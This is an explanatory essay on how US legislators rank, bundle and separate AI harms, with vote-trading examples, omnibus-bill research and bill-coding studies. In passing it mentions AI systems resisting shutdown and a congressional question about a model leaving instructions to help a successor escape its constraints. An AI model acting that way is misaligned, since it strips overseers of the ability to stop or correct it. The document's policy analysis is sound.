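# How Legislators Rank and Combine AI Harms in Law

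## AI harms and the ways a law can rank them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover harms that have little in common beyond the technology. Legislators have written rules for hiring software that discriminates, sexual images of people who never posed for them, chatbots that befriend children, and very capable models that might help someone build a weapon or act in ways their developers cannot stop. Legislatures have limited time, staff and money, so they end up devoting more to some of these harms than to others, often without setting out to rank them.

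The US House Energy and Commerce Committee has dealt with both ends of that range. It approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar's Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*. The act requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), once a victim reports them. On 17 December 2025, the House committee's oversight panel held a hearing on AI and biotechnology. One witness, Dr. Pannu, told members that Congress could make gene synthesis screening mandatory, according to the committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Such screening checks orders for manufactured DNA to prevent people from buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen.

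Victims of deepfakes can tell legislators what happened to them. *Filling Legal Gaps and Bolstering Enforcement Can Help Combat Harmful Deepfakes*, published by the House Oversight Committee, quotes one victim's mother, who told a House panel that her daughter had felt "helpless and powerless". There has not been an AI-assisted epidemic, so on that subject members have to work from experts' forecasts instead of victims' testimony. Subcommittees can meet on the same day, but the full committee has a limited number of sessions in which to amend and approve bills on both subjects.

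### Four kinds of harm

Present harm is damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy loss, deepfakes, unsafe chatbots or lost jobs. In September 2025, a mother using the name Jane Doe told a Senate subcommittee that her son had changed within months of downloading Character.AI, a chatbot app rated for ages 12 and up. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley published her account in *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025).

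Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, for example by committing fraud or developing weapons. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned senators that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons, as Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes very large harm, which statutes usually define by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The biological attack Amodei describes would qualify if it spread far enough, as would an AI-run cyberattack that left a region without power for weeks.

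Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop. House Democrats raised this concern in August 2026 when they sent OpenAI 23 questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

These terms overlap because each describes a different feature of an event. Present harm refers to when the harm happens, misuse to whether a person intended it, catastrophic risk to how large it would be, and loss of control to whether anyone can stop the system. A sexual deepfake is therefore both a present harm and a misuse.

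A single chatbot can cause all four kinds of harm. It may encourage a lonely teenager toward self-harm, write scam emails for a fraudster, and guide a would-be poisoner through a difficult step in making a pathogen. If it can also run programs and copy files, it may keep working on a task after its operators try to shut it down. The teenager's case does not count as loss of control, even though no developer wanted it, because the company can still retrain the chatbot or switch it off.

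Legislators also blur these distinctions, sometimes for good reason. A US Senate panel called its hearing of 30 September 2026 "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision). Members asked how rogue agents would contribute to future cyberattacks and how to hold developers liable, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The hearing grouped loss of control with ordinary hacking, and a defense against one may well help against the other.

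### From draft to enforcement

A bill can lose a provision at any step from drafting to enforcement. The steps below are the ones used in the US Congress, and state legislatures follow much the same process.

**Drafting.** A legislator and their staff write the text, usually with advice from companies and advocates. A harm they leave out stays out unless someone adds it later. They can also split a bill, as House members did in July 2026 when they introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The new bill would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

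Leaders send the bill to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and then a "markup", where members amend and vote on it. Most bills never get that far, and those that do may leave committee with unsolved problems. When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a deepfake reporting system in June 2026, a few senators still had free-speech concerns that they expected to resolve before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

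Members can amend the text again on the floor, and the two chambers must agree on identical wording. In 2025, Congress removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill before the president signed it, according to the legal directory Legal 500.

**Vote.** Leaders choose which bills get floor time. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One chamber can also delay a bill that the other has passed. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, passed the Senate in January 2026. Ten months later, Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask the House for a vote. She said that more than 100,000 such images of her exist online (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push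 for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). A bill dies if it has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress.

The president or governor can sign or veto a bill. A veto normally applies to the whole bill, so it also blocks clauses that nobody objected to. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on biased AI systems in 2025.

**Enforcement.** A signed law can have little or no effect if it is delayed, blocked in court or poorly enforced. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, then delayed it until at least June 2026. Federal judges blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds. At a hearing, a House sponsor of online child-safety rules said that a law that courts strike down "does not protect a child", according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens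 Online*. Money and staff matter as much. When the TAKE IT DOWN Act went through committee, Democrats warned that it would fail without a working Federal Trade Commission, the agency meant to enforce it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The Virginia, Colorado, Hawaii and California cases all come from *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The primer also reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight.

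### Four marks of rank

Since provisions drop out along the way, what a legislator calls urgent is weak evidence of how a law ranks harms. Four things are easier to check:

- **Mention.** The harm appears somewhere in the text, perhaps only in the opening statement of purpose.
- **Binding duty.** Somebody identifiable must do something, or stop doing it. "May" and "should" do not count.
- **Penalty.** Breaking the duty costs something, such as a fine or a lawsuit.
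- **Survival to enforcement.** The duty is in force, and an agency, a prosecutor or a victim can act on it.

Take an invented state bill, the AI Protection Act. Its opening section warns that AI may escape human control and kill many people, and adds that AI also costs jobs, discriminates against job applicants and makes sexual deepfakes easy to produce. The rest of the bill has four sections:

1. Anyone who shares a sexual deepfake without consent owes the person shown $50,000.
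2. Employers must test hiring software for bias every year or pay up to $10,000.
3. Developers of frontier models must publish a plan for preventing loss of control. The section sets no penalty.
4. The labor department may study job losses if funds allow.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually identify it by the computing power used to train it. Section 3 is a frontier provision, a clause that puts duties on the developers of such models. Suppose the bill passes, and employers then persuade the legislature to postpone section 2 by two years.

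| Harm | Mention | Binding duty | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biased hiring software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for two years |
| Loss of control | Yes, first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost jobs | Yes | No | No | No duty to enforce |

Deepfakes rank highest and lost jobs lowest. The marks do not settle the order of the other two harms. One carries a fine that nobody can yet collect, and the other carries a duty that is already in force but that a developer can ignore without penalty. Someone who read only the opening section would rank loss of control first.

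Penalty size is also a coarse guide to how a law ranks harms, because penalties can differ in who may bring the case. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim could sue for $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). California's law on frontier models allows penalties of up to $1 million, but only the state attorney general can sue. The larger penalty is not necessarily the stronger deterrent, since the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, as Curl and Rozenshtein note in *Mapping AI Policy*.

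A harm can also score low for reasons other than being seen as unimportant. It is hard to write a legal duty about bias because researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another. In other cases, existing law may already cover the harm, so a new clause would add little.

### Bundling and crowding out

Bundling means putting provisions on different kinds of AI harm in one bill, so that they pass or fail together. The invented AI Protection Act is a bundle. A real draft bill from June 2026 is similar. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, two House members, one from each party, proposed that large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and that states be barred for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models". The second provision is an example of preemption,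 in which a federal law blocks state laws on the same matter. Preemption is not a harm, so the draft does not quite fit the definition, but its two provisions would still pass or fail together.

The press describes both Colorado's discrimination law and California's frontier law as landmark AI legislation. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that this will lead policymakers to think one omnibus "AI" bill is enough, when they will probably need many. They also understand that politicians might prefer an omnibus bill because one high-profile bill can win more votes at the next election than several small ones.

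Crowding out happens when one harm's place in a law, debate or budget causes another harm to get less than it otherwise would. Causation is hard to show. Good evidence would be a provision that legislators traded away, delayed or left unfunded because of another one. For instance, successive versions of a bill might show that the hiring section disappeared in the week the frontier section was added, and a negotiator might have said on record that one was traded for the other. Or a budget might move auditors from a discrimination unit to a new frontier office. The delay in the invented bill would not count, because employers won it by lobbying, but it would if the sponsors had given up the hiring section's start date to save the frontier section.

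Two harms appearing side by side is much weaker evidence of how legislators rank them. The Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard Amodei's warning about weapons on 25 July 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The same subcommittee held a hearing on deepfakes in May 2025, listed in POPVOX's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The weapons hearing may have delayed the one on deepfakes, or brought it forward by getting senators interested in AI generally, and the dates fit either explanation.

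Shares can mislead in the same way. Suppose a committee holds five AI hearings one year, four of them on present harms, and twelve the next, six of them on present harms. The present-harm share falls from 80% to 50%, while the number of present-harm hearings rises from four to six. Whether the other subjects displaced any present-harm hearings depends on how many the committee would have held without those subjects, which nobody observes.

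If another bill delayed the DEFIANCE Act, the deepfake bill, in the House, the farm bill is as likely a cause as any AI bill. The attention that frontier models got in 2026 may not explain the delay, because the bill on frontier developers was also stuck in September. By late November the House had less than three weeks of scheduled work left, and members were trying to avert a government shutdown while also handling the defense bill, the farm bill, college athletics and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026).

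Comparing a law's successive texts can also miss crowding out. If nobody drafted a clause because the relevant staff were busy elsewhere, the texts will contain no trace of it.

### Rankings built into the list of harms

Some of the ranking happens before anyone drafts a clause, when somebody decides what the kinds of harm are. Curl and Rozenshtein advise legislators to begin by naming the harm they want to address, and offer six classes:

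1. misinformation and disinformation
2. bias in automated decisions
3. invasions of privacy, including surveillance
4. economic damage from automation, including wider inequality
5. security threats
6. psychological harms

The primer has no separate class for loss of control. Its abstract lists "rogue AI systems" among the topics of state bills, and a later passage includes autonomous AI systems among the actors that courts would struggle to reach. But the primer puts the laws closest to the subject, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under security threats, alongside phishing emails and military weapons. Most of that class is about people using AI to attack other people.

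Curl and Rozenshtein call the list illustrative, "neither mutually exclusive nor comprehensive", and do not present it as a judgment of importance. They leave out environmental damage and copyright. Their example of overlap is algorithmic pricing, where a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. This can invade privacy, raise costs and discriminate at the same time.

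Still, the list probably influences anyone who uses it as intended. A legislator who works down the six classes will think about chatbots and loneliness, because psychological harm has its own heading. Nothing in the list makes them consider a model that its own developer cannot shut down. They may reach it through security threats, but that heading brings attackers to mind first, and the primer's general advice to strengthen defenses where possible, with examples like vaccines and automatic software patching, works best against attackers.

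Other lists emphasize different harms. The *AI Legislative Guide* from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, gives legislators five issues. One is powerful systems built in secret, and the proposed remedies include mandatory testing and independent audits. Jobs and children each get an entry, but bias in hiring or credit does not. Georgetown University's AGORA archive and MIT's classification of AI risks, which researchers use to count bills, divide the field in still other ways. Researchers who used the primer's six classes would find no bills on loss of control, even if legislators had written many.

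## Arguments for combining harms in one law and for separating them

A legislator who wants a provision on frontier AI can introduce it as a separate bill or add it to a bill that colleagues already like for another reason, such as one on child safety. Political scientists have studied this choice for decades, mostly on budgets and other subjects far from AI. Their theories of attention, vote trading and omnibus bills (very large bills that combine many subjects) lead to different recommendations.

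### Limited attention

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that legislatures receive more information from lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and constituents than they have time to attend to. Congress copes by leaving most subjects to the subcommittees, agencies and interest groups that deal with them year after year. These specialists can work on many subjects at once, and policy under them changes slowly. A big change usually needs the president and the whole of Congress, who can take up only a few subjects at a time. Problems therefore build up until public anger or a campaign forces one onto the agenda, and then Congress may change a great deal at once, sometimes too much. This pattern is called "punctuated equilibrium".

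Other subjects can keep a problem off the agenda without anyone deciding that it matters less. In the 1950s and 1960s, congressional hearings on the economy did not rise and fall with unemployment. Jones and Baumgartner suspect that the Cold War, the Vietnam War and unrest in American cities took up Congress's attention. By the same logic, a warning about AI that could lead to a law in a quiet year might lead to nothing during a war.

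A frontier provision waits a long time among specialists and gets only a few short chances at a vote, and concern about a different AI harm may create one of them. If parents' anger about chatbots puts AI before the whole Congress, a frontier provision in the same bill gets a vote it might not get for years on its own. I expect this is the main attraction of bundling for people who worry about catastrophic risk.

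The theory also gives a reason for doubt, because members tend to look at a subject from one side at a time. Policymakers in the 1950s saw nuclear power as progress, but by the 1960s people associated it with environmental damage, workplace accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons. A member who thinks of AI as a child-safety problem may not look at the frontier provision at all. This inattention helps the provision if the member would have opposed it, but hurts it if a negotiator wants something to drop.

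Public worry moves some subjects up the agenda, and official statistics move others. Jones and Baumgartner found that Congress held more hearings on the economy when more people named it in polls as the country's most important problem. Unemployment made no difference once they accounted for that worry. On crime, hearings followed the reported crime rate, and the polls had no effect. Catastrophic AI risk has no regular statistic like the crime rate, so people who want laws on it depend more on public worry, experts and incidents.

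Attention is also more limited in some parts of Congress's work than in others. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, Congress added hearings on human services, law, infrastructure and the environment without giving up its older subjects. The number of hearings leveled off at around 1,700 and fell only after Republicans won both houses in 1994. The eleven AI bills that waited after clearing committee in 2026 suggest that floor time is scarcer than hearing time. Researchers have not settled whether a crowded agenda shifts attention to other issues. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) describes this as a question that earlier work had left open.

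### Vote trading

Legislators trade votes, or "logroll", when each supports something they mildly dislike in return for support on something they care about. A hypothetical chamber of 100 members shows how this could help a frontier provision. Each member assigns a value to every part of a bill and votes yes if the values add up to more than zero. A bill needs 51 votes to pass.

| Bloc | Seats | Child safety | Catastrophic risk | Package |
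|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| B | 30 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| C | 30 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| **Votes in favor** | | **40** | **30** | **70** |

Bloc A cares about child safety and would slightly prefer to have no rules on catastrophic risk. Bloc B has the opposite preferences, and bloc C dislikes both kinds of rules. Each part fails alone, but a law combining them passes with 70 votes.

Blocs A and B could trade votes on separate bills, with B voting for the child-safety bill in March and A voting for the catastrophic-risk bill in June. But by June, A would already have what it wanted and would do better by breaking its promise. A single bill removes that danger, a point *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) makes about local spending projects.

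The deal could still fail, even with 70 votes behind it. Suppose a member of bloc C moves to strike the catastrophic-risk part. Blocs A and C would prefer the bill without it, so the motion could pass with 70 votes. The child-safety part would then fail, 40 to 60, and blocs A and B would want the package back. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) discusses this kind of cycling, which may be rare in practice. Bloc A can stop it by voting against the motion, if its members foresee the result, and leaders can stop it by refusing to allow amendments.

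Vote trades can also leave some people worse off. Across all 100 members the package is worth +20, but bloc C loses 120. Child safety alone would have been worth +30 but could not pass. In a smaller example from Gilbert, two of three legislators trade votes and gain 35 between them. The third loses 5 in one version and 50 in another, so the same trade can produce a net gain or a net loss. Gilbert adds that constituents may lose even when every legislator in the deal gains.

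Different numbers reverse the result.

| Bloc | Seats | Child safety | Catastrophic risk | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Q | 40 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| R | 10 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| S | 25 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Votes in favor** | | **65** | **35** | **35** |

The child safety bill now passes on its own with 65 votes. Adding catastrophic risk provisions gains the 10 votes of bloc R but loses the 40 votes of bloc Q, so the combined bill fails, and the child safety provisions fail with it.

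Much of the difference comes from whether the popular part can pass on its own. Bloc A accepted rules it disliked because it had no other way to get child safety, while Bloc Q can get child safety without accepting such rules. Overlap between the two groups of supporters also matters. Nobody in the first chamber already supports both parts, so the two groups add up to 70. In the second, 25 of the 35 supporters of catastrophic-risk rules would have voted for child safety anyway.

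How strongly a bloc dislikes a provision also matters. If bloc Q minded the catastrophic-risk part by only half a point instead of three, its total would be +0.5 and the package would pass with 75 votes. Bloc Q would still prefer a bill on child safety alone, so this works only if leaders never let it vote on one. Gilbert calls a provision that passes this way a "rider". Its opponents vote for it and get nothing in return, whereas both partners in a logroll gain.

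Both examples assume that members cannot amend the package. If they could, 65 members of the second chamber would vote to strike the catastrophic-risk part, leaving the child-safety part in place. The examples also leave out party pressure, campaign money and any benefit of combining the two parts, such as a shared agency.

According to the theory, legislators should therefore bundle a frontier provision with something that also lacks a majority, not with something that would pass anyway. This is hard to apply because nobody has such numbers for real members. A recorded vote on a package shows only whether a member's total was above zero.

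### Omnibus bills

In an omnibus bill, leaders start with a core that members feel they must pass, often a budget, and attach other measures to it. Members argue about the core and give the rest little attention. When someone asked Senator Robert Byrd what was in the October 1998 omnibus spending bill, he answered, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity."

Krutz traced 3,190 bills from 1979 to 1994 and found that leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16%, to omnibus bills. Opposition made attachment more likely, raising an even chance to about 80% if it came from Congress and 89% if it came from the president. Those figures show the effects at their largest. For a bill starting at the average of 16%, opposition in Congress would raise the chance to roughly 43%.

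Leaders also favored bills on subjects that many committees share, since an omnibus bill gets around quarrels between committees. They avoided attaching prominent bills. A bill that otherwise had a 50% chance of being attached had about a 6% chance if the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, gave it much more space than average. Krutz attributes this to members wanting a say on prominent bills and being able to remove leaders who deny them one.

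A frontier provision partly fits this profile, because it has opponents and AI comes before many committees. But while an obscure reporting duty might pass unnoticed in a larger bill, a provision that makes the national news probably would not. Congress, for example, removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill.

Nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz studied became law. This finding applies to AI provisions attached to a spending or defense bill, but not necessarily to a bill made up only of AI provisions. Leaders build an omnibus bill around something that members feel they must pass, and an AI-only bill contains nothing of that kind.

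The quality of omnibus bills tends to suffer because committees often do less work on them. Senator John McCain said that members could not see the 1998 bill until the day before the final vote. A frontier AI provision needs a workable compute threshold and a clear definition of a reportable incident, and both are hard to write well in a rush. Krutz still concludes that omnibus bills are good for legislatures on the whole, because they let Congress act when it would otherwise be stuck.

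### Present-harm laws as a foundation

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that rules for present harms and rules for advanced systems mostly help each other. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to meet a new threat instead of starting from nothing. If the government screens models for present harms before release, it has a better chance of spotting a dangerous one. "Red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal toxic answers, dangerous information the model holds, and how easily people can manipulate it.

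They also expect concern about catastrophe to help efforts against discrimination and privacy harms, because it brings attention and money and may win over politicians who aren't moved by those issues.

Tokson and colleagues' argument works best for duties on the companies that build models, such as the screening and red teaming they give as examples. Many present-harm laws instead put duties on users, such as employers who buy hiring software. An agency that spent five years auditing employers would learn about employment but would still need new staff and new legal powers to inspect a frontier developer. Tokson and colleagues want oversight at every stage, from design to later changes, so a law that covered only users would not do all they propose.

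They also say that getting AI onto the agenda is the difficult step. But Jones and Baumgartner found that, for Congress in general, getting a hearing is fairly easy and "policy commitments come hard". If this finding is right, a shared interest in AI could produce many joint hearings and few frontier provisions.

Their history partly supports Tokson and colleagues on the value of an existing law, though. Hearings stayed numerous for years after the burst of lawmaking from about 1964 to 1980, probably because Congress had to oversee the new programs and repair the statutes. Subjects that have agencies do not easily drop off the congressional agenda. But amendment can also weaken a law, since its opponents may seek changes at the same time.

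### Narrow bills

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *What Will Drive State AI Legislation in 2025?*, argues on practical grounds for packages of separate bills. A contentious section can delay a large bill until the legislative session ends. If the bill is enacted but was carelessly drafted, a court that strikes down one section may put the whole law at risk. Separate laws limit the effect of such a ruling. For example, the ruling that blocked California's election-deepfake law did not affect the state's other AI laws. A federal judge declined to block a similar law in Minnesota.

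The standard answer to the courtroom argument is a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one section. But such a clause weakens a vote trade. If a court struck the catastrophic-risk part from the first invented package, bloc B would be left with child-safety rules it disliked and nothing in return. Its members would have good reason to demand that both parts be void if either is struck down.

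The argument that separate bills pass more easily is stronger, but this approach favors popular subjects. Pfefferkorn's "easy wins" include bans on sexual deepfakes of children, the subject of more than 20 state laws in 2024, and rules for the government's own use of AI. A legislature could pass a dozen such bills without regulating frontier models. In 2024, California's governor signed 17 AI bills and vetoed SB 1047, the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

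Pfefferkorn calls SB 1047 comprehensive, while other writers call it targeted. The bill dealt with one kind of harm, but it would have regulated how developers build and release their models. It was controversial even though it was limited to one harm. Pfefferkorn does not oppose broad laws, and asks only that they not displace smaller ones.

### Taking the bill on offer

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) addresses people who agree that AI could cause a disaster but oppose the bills meant to prevent one. Among them is Alan Rozenshtein, a co-author of *Mapping AI Policy*. They object that key terms are vague, state officials lack the money and skill to enforce the rules, there are too few independent auditors, and fines are too small for large firms and too large for small ones.

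Salib accepts much of this but answers that the same complaints apply to almost any law. The bills in question, SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, covered only companies spending over $100 million on training, and let each company choose its own safeguards. He argues that critics should therefore compare a bill with what would happen if it failed. In June 2025 he thought the alternative was no law, since he expected nothing from Congress and no state had yet acted.

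California and New York now have laws on frontier models, so Salib's point that a first state law cannot create a patchwork is much less relevant. Critics can now point to the federal bills before the House, but they still cannot count on one passing.

The reasoning also applies to bundles, which Salib does not discuss. A supporter of frontier rules who dislikes the rest of a package should ask what would pass without it. In the first invented chamber, nothing would, so bloc B should take the deal. The one good reason to refuse a weak provision is a belief that passing it would end demand for a stronger one. If Jones and Baumgartner are right that large changes come in rare bursts, a token provision could waste the opportunity for one. Salib would presumably reply that the next opportunity may come too late, given how fast AI is improving.

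### Complaints of distraction

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical extinction above existing harms diverts money and legislators' attention from them. Companies can profit from this ranking, and Tokson and colleagues criticize technology executives who talk only about long-term risks while fighting regulation today. Yet Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned in November 2023, like Buolamwini, that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer challenges. Since executives have emphasized both kinds of risk, a company's preferred topic is a poor guide to which harm deserves a law.

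People who fear extinction have the opposite worry, that politicians will fix biased answers and fake images and then consider AI dealt with. Some add that the fight over bias has made certain politicians hostile to anything called "AI safety". Others say that measures against extinction help with other harms, but mostly not the reverse. They say a halt to building more powerful models would slow job losses as well as reduce the risk of losing control, while a bias audit of hiring software does nothing to keep a model under control. They are right about audits, but a halt would do little for someone whom existing software has already turned down for a job.

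Either complaint holds only if both causes draw on a fixed pool, such as one committee's staff or one agency's budget. If the pool can grow, or if attention shifts to AI from other subjects, both causes can gain. Researchers have tested whether news about extinction lowers public concern for present harms, but committees may not set their calendars by public concern.

Legislators are also unlikely to compare different harms openly. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001 than in the attacks themselves. Most people would still recoil from moving money from homeland security to traffic safety. Weighing unfair credit refusals against a possible engineered pandemic is even harder, because nobody can count the harm from the pandemic.

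### Single-subject rules

Most US state constitutions restrict combining subjects in one bill. Ohio's says that "No bill shall contain more than one subject" and requires the title to express that subject clearly. New Jersey adopted the first such rule in 1844, according to the Federalist Society's *Citing Rule Against Log Rolling*. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a ‘single subject’ rule* (2024) counts 43 states with some version, while the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *One Subject Rule* counts 41. The US Constitution has no such rule for Congress.

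Single-subject rules aim to prevent logrolling and riders, and to let legislators and the public see what a bill does. Their weakness is that "subject" can be read broadly or narrowly. One judge could treat artificial intelligence as a single subject and uphold a bill on deepfakes, hiring software and frontier models. Another could see the same bill as a criminal law, an employment law and a product-safety law that share a technology. As one California justice observed, almost any two measures belong together if the judge defines the subject abstractly enough.

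According to Briffault's *The Single Subject Rule*, state courts have mostly read the rule generously and rejected challenges, although they have found more violations in recent decades. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a comprehensive reform of injury lawsuits for violating the rule. In Illinois, a man escaped a gunrunning charge because the law behind it covered too many subjects, including gangs and drugs. A company accused under one section of an AI law could try the same defense.

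Gilbert would have judges ask whether each part of a bill would win a majority by itself if legislators kept their promises to one another, instead of searching for a subject. Both parts of the first invented package pass this test, because blocs A and B have a real bargain. The catastrophic-risk part fails in the version of the second chamber where bloc Q objects only mildly, because nobody offered bloc Q anything.

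The test would protect honest trades, and Gilbert argues that keeping a trade in one bill makes it easier for voters to see. But the test would require judges to guess how members would have voted and what they promised in private. Under the usual approach, sponsors of an AI bundle can take the simpler precaution of writing a title and definitions that tie every section to the same systems or companies.

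## Counts of which harms AI bills and laws cover

American legislators have written enough AI bills for researchers to count them by subject. These counts cover far more bills than any case study could, including the many that failed to pass. But someone has to decide what each bill is about, and that decision often affects the results more than the counting does.

### From bill to data

Most counts of federal documents start from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built the archive with researchers at Purdue University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how a bill gets into the archive.

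AGORA's staff gather candidate documents from Congress.gov, the Federal Register (where US agencies publish their rules), other organizations' trackers and informal lists. One person then decides whether each document "directly and substantively" addresses AI. A passing mention does not qualify a document, nor does a warning in a bill's opening findings. A document about self-driving vehicles, for example, can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence". AGORA omits older laws that cover AI only because they apply broadly, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but would include federal guidance on applying that act to discriminatory software.

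Next, staff split up what they call packages, which are large laws with a few AI provisions among unrelated material. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law Congress passes every year. Each AI-related part of an NDAA becomes a separate entry.

An annotator reads the entry in full and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes come in five groups:

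- risk factors, the features of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias or weak security
- harms, such as injury or financial loss
- governance strategies, such as audits, studies or new institutions
- incentives for compliance, such as fines and subsidies
- application domains, such as transportation or health care

Annotators look only at operative text, the part of a law that has legal effect. A second annotator then reads the same entry and discusses any disagreements with the first. To test the process, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of people. Agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.43 for the least reliable tag, so a count of a single tag can be much less reliable than the average suggests.

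Section 8411 of the 2021 NDAA requires the head of the Coast Guard to "regularly assess" unmanned vessels and satellite tracking for possible use, and to report within a year and every two years after that. Arnold and colleagues use the section as their example of the transportation tag. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* uses it as an example of an impact assessment, one of the governance strategies. The required reports also seem to fit the tag for government studies. The section counts as one AI enactment, even though the quoted text mentions no harm and the binding duty it places on the Coast Guard protects nobody from AI.

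ETO also tags some laws that call for research related to a harm without prohibiting conduct such as making deepfakes or stealing accounts. Its example of a law addressing "detrimental content" is the IOGAN Act, which directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting faked media. Its example for violations of rights orders the Secretary of Defense to study the online exploitation of service members and their families.

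### What Congress enacted up to March 2025

ETO used these tags to analyze 147 enactments by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from National Defense Authorization Acts and concerned national security. Many are sections of the same few acts, so the total is not a count of separate laws.

Most of the 147 fund research or training, commission studies, assess AI systems, bring agencies and companies together, or order someone to write further guidance. Very few set performance requirements, run pilot programs or create institutions. One exception is the 2025 NDAA's order to the National Security Agency to open an AI Security Center within 90 days.

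About twice as many enactments address a risk factor as a harm. Security was the most common risk factor, followed by reliability and safety. More than half of the entries on security deal with cybersecurity, and one of ETO's examples orders an evaluation of products that protect the Defense Department's mobile phones. The most common harms were damage to health or safety, violations of rights, and damage to infrastructure, often in a military setting such as defending against swarms of drones.

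ETO suggests that Congress may have cared more about harnessing AI than about its downsides. That is plausible, but the kind of bill that passes probably explains part of the pattern. Congress passes an NDAA every year and few stand-alone AI bills, so its AI enactments lean toward subjects that fit easily in a defense act, such as security, rather than subjects like hiring discrimination. The 147 enactments therefore reflect which bills AI provisions could be attached to at least as much as which harms members worried about.

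These findings are now out of date. In 2025 Congress enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Besides the removal duty on platforms, the act made it a federal crime to publish AI-generated sexual images of children, according to Hayden (2026) in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. Unlike most of the 147, the act penalizes private people and companies. The eleven AI bills from House committees had not become law by mid-September 2026.

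### Using a language model to read the archive

Human annotators are slow, and AGORA's own codes do not separate AI systems that attackers can break into from those that pursue their own goals. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, published a pilot called *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in October 2025. They used a language model instead of human annotators to rate more than 950 AGORA documents against a list of 24 AI risks that MIT researchers had compiled. Other researchers have since applied the list to state committee reports.

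To choose the model, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Six documents is a small test, especially for rare subjects. If they were typical of the federal documents in the archive, each had about a one in eighteen chance of mentioning an AI system pursuing its own goals, so the test may not have included any cases. The team was still working on a systematic validation study when it published the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the archive as of 23 March 2026.

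The April 2026 update, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced, extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. It also changed the scoring. The pilot had used five points, and the update used three because the team found them more reliable, according to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter. The team also rewrote its instructions to make the model less overconfident. On the new scale:

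- a score of 1 means that the document does not mention the risk
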